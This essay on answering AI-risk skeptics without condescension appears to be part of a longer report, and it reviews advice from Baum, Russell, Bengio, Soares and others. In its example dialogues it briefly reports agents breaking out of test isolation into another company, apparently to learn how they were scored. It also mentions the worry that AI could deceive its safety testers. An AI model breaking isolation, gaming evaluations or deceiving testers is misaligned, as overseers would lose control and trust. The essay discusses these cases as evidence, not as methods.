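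Messages can also mislead without containing anything false. The people who wrote about a satellite attack became keener to prevent one, though imagining an attack is no evidence of how likely it is. At Harvard, the share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28% in about an hour, though specialists are still divided on the question. An advocate who tells the Hugging Face story as an escape by a scheming machine will probably frighten more people than one who adds that, according to METR, the agents were probably after the scoring method. The second version is the better answer to a skeptic, who may already know what METR found.

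The AI Impacts polls present the same choice. Participants began with a mean estimate of 24%, well above the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. A message that brought them down to the researchers' figure would have made them more accurate about expert opinion, though it would have failed as persuasion. Because counterarguments and expert estimates both seemed to lower people's fears, an advocate could conclude from the polls that messages should leave them out.

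Researchers could measure accuracy directly by showing people a message and then asking them what the median researcher thinks, what a time horizon of 12 hours means, or how a well-informed skeptic would reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's project did something like the last of these.

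## How to answer each objection without condescension

Most published advice on answering skeptics comes from advocates, and it varies with what they think a skeptic is. A skeptic who believes a falsehood needs a correction, while one who knows the evidence and still disagrees needs an argument, and may have the better one. Advocates who confuse the two condescend by answering the skeptic's supposed ignorance or motive instead of the objection.

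### Treating skepticism as misinformation

Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) gives the most detailed plan, drawing on research into false beliefs about vaccines, health care and global warming. Baum prefers preventing a falsehood to correcting it, because it can keep influencing people after they learn it is false. In one kind of experiment, people hear that volatile chemicals caused a fire and then learn that there were no chemicals. They accept the correction but still blame the chemicals when they retell the story.

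| Strategy | Baum's example or reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Educate prominent people | Climate experts briefed television weather forecasters, whose expertise is close to climate science but not the same. Most AI researchers are in a similar position on superintelligence. | They are busy, and some already believe the falsehood. |
| Make falsehoods costly to a speaker's reputation | US state legislators were less likely to make false statements after letters warned them about fact-checkers. | It can sour relationships, and some contrarians enjoy criticism. |
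| Mobilize against companies that mislead | Google employees successfully opposed their company's work on a military AI project. | Companies may respond by exaggerating their own virtue. |
| Point journalists to real open questions | A debate about which values AI should have still gives them two sides to cover. | Someone has to decide which questions are open. |
| Use the law | A US court found that tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. | That case took ten years, and the facts about superintelligence are less settled. |
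| Build expert consensus and publicize it | Hearing about the consensus makes people more likely to accept climate science. | Experts on superintelligence have little consensus to publicize. |
| Address people's motives for believing falsehoods | Tell AI researchers that their work is valuable, then explain why superintelligence may be possible. | It can sound like flattery. |
| Warn people before they hear a falsehood | People resist a rumor better if they already know why it is wrong. | A warning can also turn them against a true claim. |
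| Explain in detail why a claim is false | Detailed refutations work best in science teaching. | They need more attention than a television interview allows. |

The plan depends on knowing which claims are false. Baum's definition of misinformation includes claims that people present as true and later find to be false, so on every unsettled question one side is already spreading misinformation. For example, Nick Bostrom fears that an AI system would learn to deceive its safety testers before they noticed that it was unsafe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects them to notice first. Baum says that for any given system one of these views is misinformation, but nobody knows which. Because much about superintelligence is unresolved, he urges extra caution in calling a claim false. An advocate who ignores this caution and uses the plan on skeptics in general is assuming that the skeptics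 are wrong, which is the very point in dispute.

But some claims are plainly false, and correcting them isn't condescending. In February 2018 Steven Pinker wrote in *Popular Science* that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build AGI, partly because the concept was "barely coherent". Baum had counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches, and DeepMind, which Google had bought for £400 million.

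Baum calls the remark about coherence false too, because AGI has its own journal and professional society. But a field can have both and still be confused about its central concept. Goldfeder and colleagues later argued that AGI research is confused in this way. Pinker's sentence therefore needed a correction on one claim and an argument about the other. Baum's suggested message, "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", provides neither. Stuart Russell did better by talking to Pinker. They spent about 42 minutes of a Future of Life Institute podcast on whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity.

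Baum is fairer about motives than most, because he looks for them on both sides. People who warn about superintelligence may be attached to the importance of their cause, just as AI researchers may want to protect their field. But he suggests that some people reject superintelligence because the thought of being outperformed hurts their self-worth. A skeptic whose doubts are about training data would find that insulting, and reassurance would not answer those doubts. Baum's advice to avoid saying "X is false" is also out of date, because it relied on the backfire effect, which later, larger experiments mostly failed to find.

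### "Denialism" and deflection

Yampolskiy takes the comparison with climate change further. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. At first he calls doubts about superintelligence "skepticism" instead, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. He describes skeptics as smart and ethical. But when he discusses countermeasures, he writes of "denialism" among AI researchers in general and says that education seems to be the only solution. He thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

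People can remain skeptical without being uninformed or unintelligent. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project were neither, and their median estimate hardly moved. Yampolskiy says that both sides agree on the importance of education, because the 2009 AAAI panel recommended it too. But the panel wanted to teach the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, so the two sides disagree about what to teach.

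Yampolskiy suggests having juries of scientists from outside the field evaluate particular claims, since safety researchers have biases just as skeptics do. He also passes on advice from research on introducing AI risk to general audiences, such as asking listeners what they think human-level AI would do, and avoiding science fiction and overly vivid disasters. He credits early skeptics with restraining the field's overoptimistic predictions and so improving its research. Critics can be condescending too, and he collected dozens of insults they have aimed at people worried about AI, including "megalomaniacal", "paranoid" and "fearmongers".

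Russell's *Human Compatible*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, sorts the reactions of technical audiences into three kinds. Some people deny that the problem is real. Others deflect, accepting that it is real but arguing that people shouldn't try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, because other things matter more or because it is better not to mention it. Others propose a quick fix, such as keeping the AI in a box. Each reaction needs a different reply. Someone who doubts the problem needs evidence, someone with other priorities needs a comparison of what work on each would achieve, and someone with a quick fix needs to hear how it could fail.

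But "deflection" implies that the speaker is avoiding the subject. In Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a reviewer admired Russell's writing and complained mainly that too many people write about superintelligence instead of more pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice, which is a sincere view about priorities. Russell says people who hold this view think there are more important things to focus on "than the end of civilization", which makes their objection sound absurd by adding his own conclusion to it.

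Russell also lists arguments that he thinks hardly merit refutation. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but haven't taken over the world. A one-sentence reply, that calculators can only do arithmetic, would show someone who found the argument convincing what was wrong with it. He does answer Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet it still means something to say that people are smarter, and chimpanzees have suffered for it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) approved of his treating such objections "with the contempt they deserve", but the chimpanzee example is just as good without the contempt.

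Russell is inconsistent about motives. When Oren Etzioni attributed fear of AI to ignorance, Russell rightly called this ad hominem, an argument against the person. Yet when the AI100 group wrote in a report that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, Russell suspected "tribalism". He had already noted that the report gave no argument for its claim, and that was enough of a reply.

### Bengio's concessions

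Bengio's 2024 essay is a series of replies, most of which begin "For those who think" and name a belief. He often starts by agreeing with part of the belief. To people who say that AI can't have true intelligence, he grants that it can't if "true" means "the way humans are intelligent", then says that the danger depends on what AI can do. This shifts the dispute from the meaning of a word to capabilities, which people can test.

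Some of his concessions are large. He accepts that the chatbots of 2024 didn't reason or plan as well as people, that new breakthroughs may be needed and that AGI may take decades. He also accepts that nobody has a reliable quantitative model of the risk, and that expert surveys alone are not enough to determine policy. None of this makes him less worried, because his case depends on the stakes and the lack of any proven method of control.

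Bengio's reply about Pascal's wager is a good example of answering the objection people actually make. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because going to hell would be an infinite loss. Skeptics say that warnings about extinction use the same trick, and Yampolskiy did use it when he multiplied a tiny probability by the infinite value of the universe. Without defending the trick, Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a probability of 5%, which isn't tiny, and that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite.

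Bengio is sometimes condescending too. He asks who could say "with honesty and true humility" that big advances are certainly not coming soon, which implies that anyone who says so is dishonest or arrogant. He also remarks that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and lobbies with a financial interest. He has already answered those arguments by comparing the benefits of speed with the risks, so mentioning their source adds little.

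### Who has to prove what

Skeptics and advocates both often say the other side has to prove its case. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. Yampolskiy says AI developers, like other manufacturers, must show their products are safe. On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion.

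Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that AI transforming the world within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he added that specific arguments for a date after 2100 are close to nonexistent. A skeptic can answer that the lack of an argument for a late date isn't evidence for an early one. How extraordinary the claim is also depends on which reference class one chooses.

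Anyone who makes a claim has to support it, whether the claim is "superhuman AI is impossible" or "superhuman AI will arrive by 2030". Someone who says only "I'm not convinced" hasn't made a claim about AI, so they don't have to prove anything.

The evidence needed to justify a policy depends on what the policy costs and how much it would help. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A duty to report serious incidents costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A long halt to development costs 100 units and removes nine tenths of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 11%. A skeptic who puts the chance at 3% should support the reporting rule and oppose the halt. If the harm were ten times as great, both thresholds would be ten times lower, so two people who agree on the evidence can still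 disagree about the halt if they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be.

Putting the whole burden of proof on one side decides the policy without comparing the two cases. Yampolskiy likens proving that an advanced AI is safe to proving that a pit bull is safe around everyone, and says the best anyone can hope for is some chance of safe behavior. If no developer could ever meet his standard, it amounts to a ban, and he would have to defend it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Requiring such evidence first would therefore rule out precautions.

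Aryeh Englander argued similarly in a comment on AI Snake Oil that if forecasts of the risk are unreliable, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. He was happy with policies that make sense across a range of estimates, as the reporting rule does, but he didn't conclude that governments should restrict AI.

### Seven working standards

Advocates can draw some rules from the strengths and faults of this advice. Skeptics should follow these rules too, and Newport broke the last one when he called Anthropic's employees too weird to act reasonably.

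1. Restate the objection until the person who made it accepts your version. This takes a few seconds and shows whether the person doubts the machine, the speaker or the date.
2. Answer the version that the person holds. Most informed skeptics doubt present methods, and a proof that some machine could be superhuman would leave them exactly where they were.
3. Concede what is right, and say what follows from it. If an advocate defends a bad point, listeners will reasonably wonder about the good ones. A concession also lets both people move on to what they really disagree about.
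4. Match your confidence to the evidence for each claim. An advocate can be confident that no known proof rules out superhuman AI and still be unsure of the date by decades. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, finds little empirical evidence behind estimates of catastrophe, which are often experts' best guesses. If a number is a guess, say so.
5. Disclose your interests before anyone asks. Listeners need them to judge how far to discount your word, and they may think you were hiding an interest if they find it themselves.
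6. Name something that would change your mind, preferably something that could happen within a few years. It is unfair to ask skeptics to keep an open mind if nothing could alter your own view.
7. Never answer with motive or credentials alone. Credentials are a reason to take someone's testimony seriously, and a motive is a reason to check it, but neither shows which step of an argument is wrong.

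### "It just predicts the next word"

The three exchanges below are invented. In the first, a software engineer tells an advocate at a dinner, "These models just predict the next word. However big you make them, they'll never be smarter than the best people."

The advocate could reply, "People say that about every breakthrough. Have you read any of the research? Nobel Prize winners are worried about this. What do you think you know that they don't?"

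A better reply would be, "Do you mean that a system that learns to imitate text can't do better than the people who wrote it? You may be right that language models will stall, and nobody can show you a design for a superhuman machine. But I don't think that rules out other kinds of machine, because brains are physical too and I know of no reason why the best human should be the limit. Language models have also gone further than many people expected. This year one solved a set of research-level math problems almost completely, though a computer can check those answers, which isn't true of most work. If the next few generations of much larger models got no better at new kinds of problem, I'd agree with you about language models. What would change your mind?"

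| Condescending line | Better line | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "People say that about every breakthrough." | "You mean that a system that learns to imitate text can't do better than the people who wrote it. Is that right?" | People also say it about ideas that fail, so the comparison proves nothing. The restatement lets the engineer correct a misunderstanding. |
| "Have you read any of the research?" | "You may be right that language models will stall, and nobody can show you a design for a superhuman machine." | The engineer may know more about the research than the advocate does. The concession is true, and it separates present methods from all possible machines. |
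| "Nobel Prize winners are worried about this." | The sentences about brains and math problems | The prizewinners' worry doesn't address next-word prediction. The engineer can examine the argument about brains and look up the math result, whose main weakness the advocate has admitted. |
| "What do you think you know that they don't?" | The sentence about larger models, then "What would change your mind?" | The condescending question asks for credentials. The better one asks for a test, after the advocate has offered one. |

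In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares recommends almost the same question about Nobel laureates as a reply to dismissive people. The question is fair when someone has said that no serious scientist is worried, because the names refute that. But the engineer made a claim about language models. He could answer that Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, shares his doubts, and neither of them would have learned anything about next-word prediction.

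### "They're all selling something"

A neighbor says, "Every one of these warnings comes from somebody who makes money from AI. It's free advertising."

The condescending reply is, "That's a conspiracy theory. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, so it's obviously real. You just don't want to think about it, because it's frightening."

The better answer is, "I don't put much weight on what the executives say either, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. I work for a nonprofit that wants AI regulated, so I have an interest too. Some people have given up money to speak out, which makes me think they're sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, so I'd rather point to something that happened than to what anyone believes. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test broke into another company. METR looked into it and thinks the agents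 were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, so I'm not saying they wanted to take over. I think it shows that companies can lose control of systems much weaker than the ones they're trying to build. If someone at OpenAI had told the agents to attack, I'd stop using the example."

Answering "That's a conspiracy theory" misrepresents the neighbor's objection, because executives' warnings can work as advertising without any conspiracy. A better reply admits this, then discloses the advocate's own interest, which the neighbor would otherwise have good reason to ask about.

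Both replies cite Coxon's resignation, but "So it's obviously real" presents it as proof of the danger, while the better reply presents it only as a sign of sincerity.

"You just don't want to think about it" is a guess about the neighbor's motive. The neighbor could as easily say that the advocate enjoys feeling important, and neither could prove it. The advocate instead describes an event that the neighbor can accept without trusting an executive's opinion, and includes METR's undramatic explanation of it. The advocate's final sentence gives a fact that would make them drop the example.

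Even if the neighbor still says, as Gebru and Bender do, that the break-in was an ordinary security failure, the two would be discussing what happened rather than who was paid to talk about it. The advocate would then have to explain why better security might not be enough for more capable agents.

### "We have one hearing"

An advocate asks a state legislative committee for a hearing on superhuman AI. A staffer answers, "We have time for one AI hearing this session. Hiring software in this state is turning down disabled applicants right now. You want us to spend the day on something that might turn up in 2050."

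The advocate could say, "With respect, that's a distraction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will need a job. Once you understand exponential growth, you'll see this is the only issue that matters."

Or the advocate could say, "Then hold the hearing on the hiring software. It's hurting people now, you have witnesses, and you might be able to pass a law this year. I can't tell you that a day on superhuman AI would do as much good. But I don't think all the work on it can wait until 2050. My guess is that there's a one-in-four chance it arrives within 15 years, but many forecasters would say less. Could you ask your witnesses whether companies should have to report serious AI failures to the state? That rule would cover the hiring software now and more dangerous systems later. If it would hold up the hiring bill, leave it out and I'll come back next session."

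Line by line, the replies differ as follows:

- "That's a distraction" dismisses people who are being harmed. "Then hold the hearing on the hiring software" gives up what the advocate came for, because on these facts the staff member is right.
- "Nobody will need a job" is true if AI kills everyone, but it doesn't show that this hearing would make that less likely. The better reply compares what the two hearings would achieve, and admits that the one on superhuman AI comes out worse.
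- "Once you understand exponential growth" assumes that the staff member doesn't understand it. In its place, the advocate gives an estimate of the date and says how weak it is.
- "The only issue that matters" leaves the staff member nothing to agree to. The question about reporting failures is a small request that someone who expects superhuman AI in 2050 could still accept.
- The offer to leave the rule out shows that the concession was real. An advocate who agreed to the hearing on hiring software and then filled it with talk of superhuman AI would have conceded nothing.

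The advocate concedes because the objection is correct, not to be polite. If the committee had two days, or if it had power over the companies that build the most advanced models and nobody had ever questioned them, the advocate should have argued for the original hearing. Under Russell's classification, the staff member would be deflecting, and an advocate who relied on that label might never have noticed that the staff member was right.

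### Whether courtesy hides the danger

Soares might complain that the polite advocate never told the committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky think that too many people who believe this talk about something milder. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons to speak plainly:

1. People are good at noticing when a speaker is hiding something, and arguments about an issue that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong.
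2. Hiding it is probably unnecessary. At one dinner other guests had brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.
3. Measures against deepfakes or terrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
4. There may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

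The point about honesty is the best of these, and it applies even if plain speech persuades nobody. The official's remark is weaker evidence, because he already agreed. Soares also cites early praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that blunt claims don't put off everyone in Washington, but not how a typical skeptic reacts.

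The veto of California's bill on catastrophic AI risk shows how hard it is to learn from a political defeat. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to say much more clearly that AI could cause extinction. A friend of his who helped write it took its failure as a sign that it was slightly too controversial. Soares noticed that politicians were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to big companies, and concluded that they had never understood the bill's purpose. He asks why the drafters proposed little more than annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. He admits that the evidence fitted both views. The friend was later surprised by how well the book did with endorsers, but still isn't sure the bill should have been bolder.

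Courtesy and plain speech conflict less than this dispute suggests. MIRI says in a footnote that Soares's charge of cowardice is about what people say, not their tone, and that seeming arrogant and overconfident can cause a backlash. The advocate at the committee could have added, "I think there's a real chance it would kill everyone, which is why I keep coming here," and been just as polite. Without that sentence, the staff member may have thought the advocate was worried about ordinary accidents. Russell's book also states the danger in full, including all the strange possibilities, but Slate Star Codex found that it made the risk sound normal by starting with familiar systems.

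Soares also advises people to treat the danger as obvious, because he thinks listeners pick up on shame. Speaking without shame is sensible, but the danger isn't obvious to a skeptic, and acting as if it were pressures the skeptic to agree. A commenter under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* objected to phrases such as "we can all agree", which presume the listener's opinion. The commenter thought it more courageous to state a belief and leave the listener free to reject it, because the speaker is then trusting the claim to be convincing enough.

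An advocate can state a serious claim plainly and still admit uncertainty: "I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone. Some good forecasters say it's well under 1%. I can't prove they're wrong, but I don't think we should take even a 1% chance." Listeners then know what the advocate fears, how likely they think it is, and who disagrees. Vague hedging can hide all of this. "Advanced AI may pose significant challenges under some circumstances" could refer to extinction or to a bad chatbot. An advocate who thinks the chance is 95% should say so just as plainly, and explain why so many informed people give much lower figures.

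Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote the qualified statement about the book. He was skeptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction, but said this might be a failure of imagination on his part. He still favored prudent steps against the worst cases and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. It would be inaccurate for an advocate to present him as a convert, and insulting to call him a denier when he already supports precautions.
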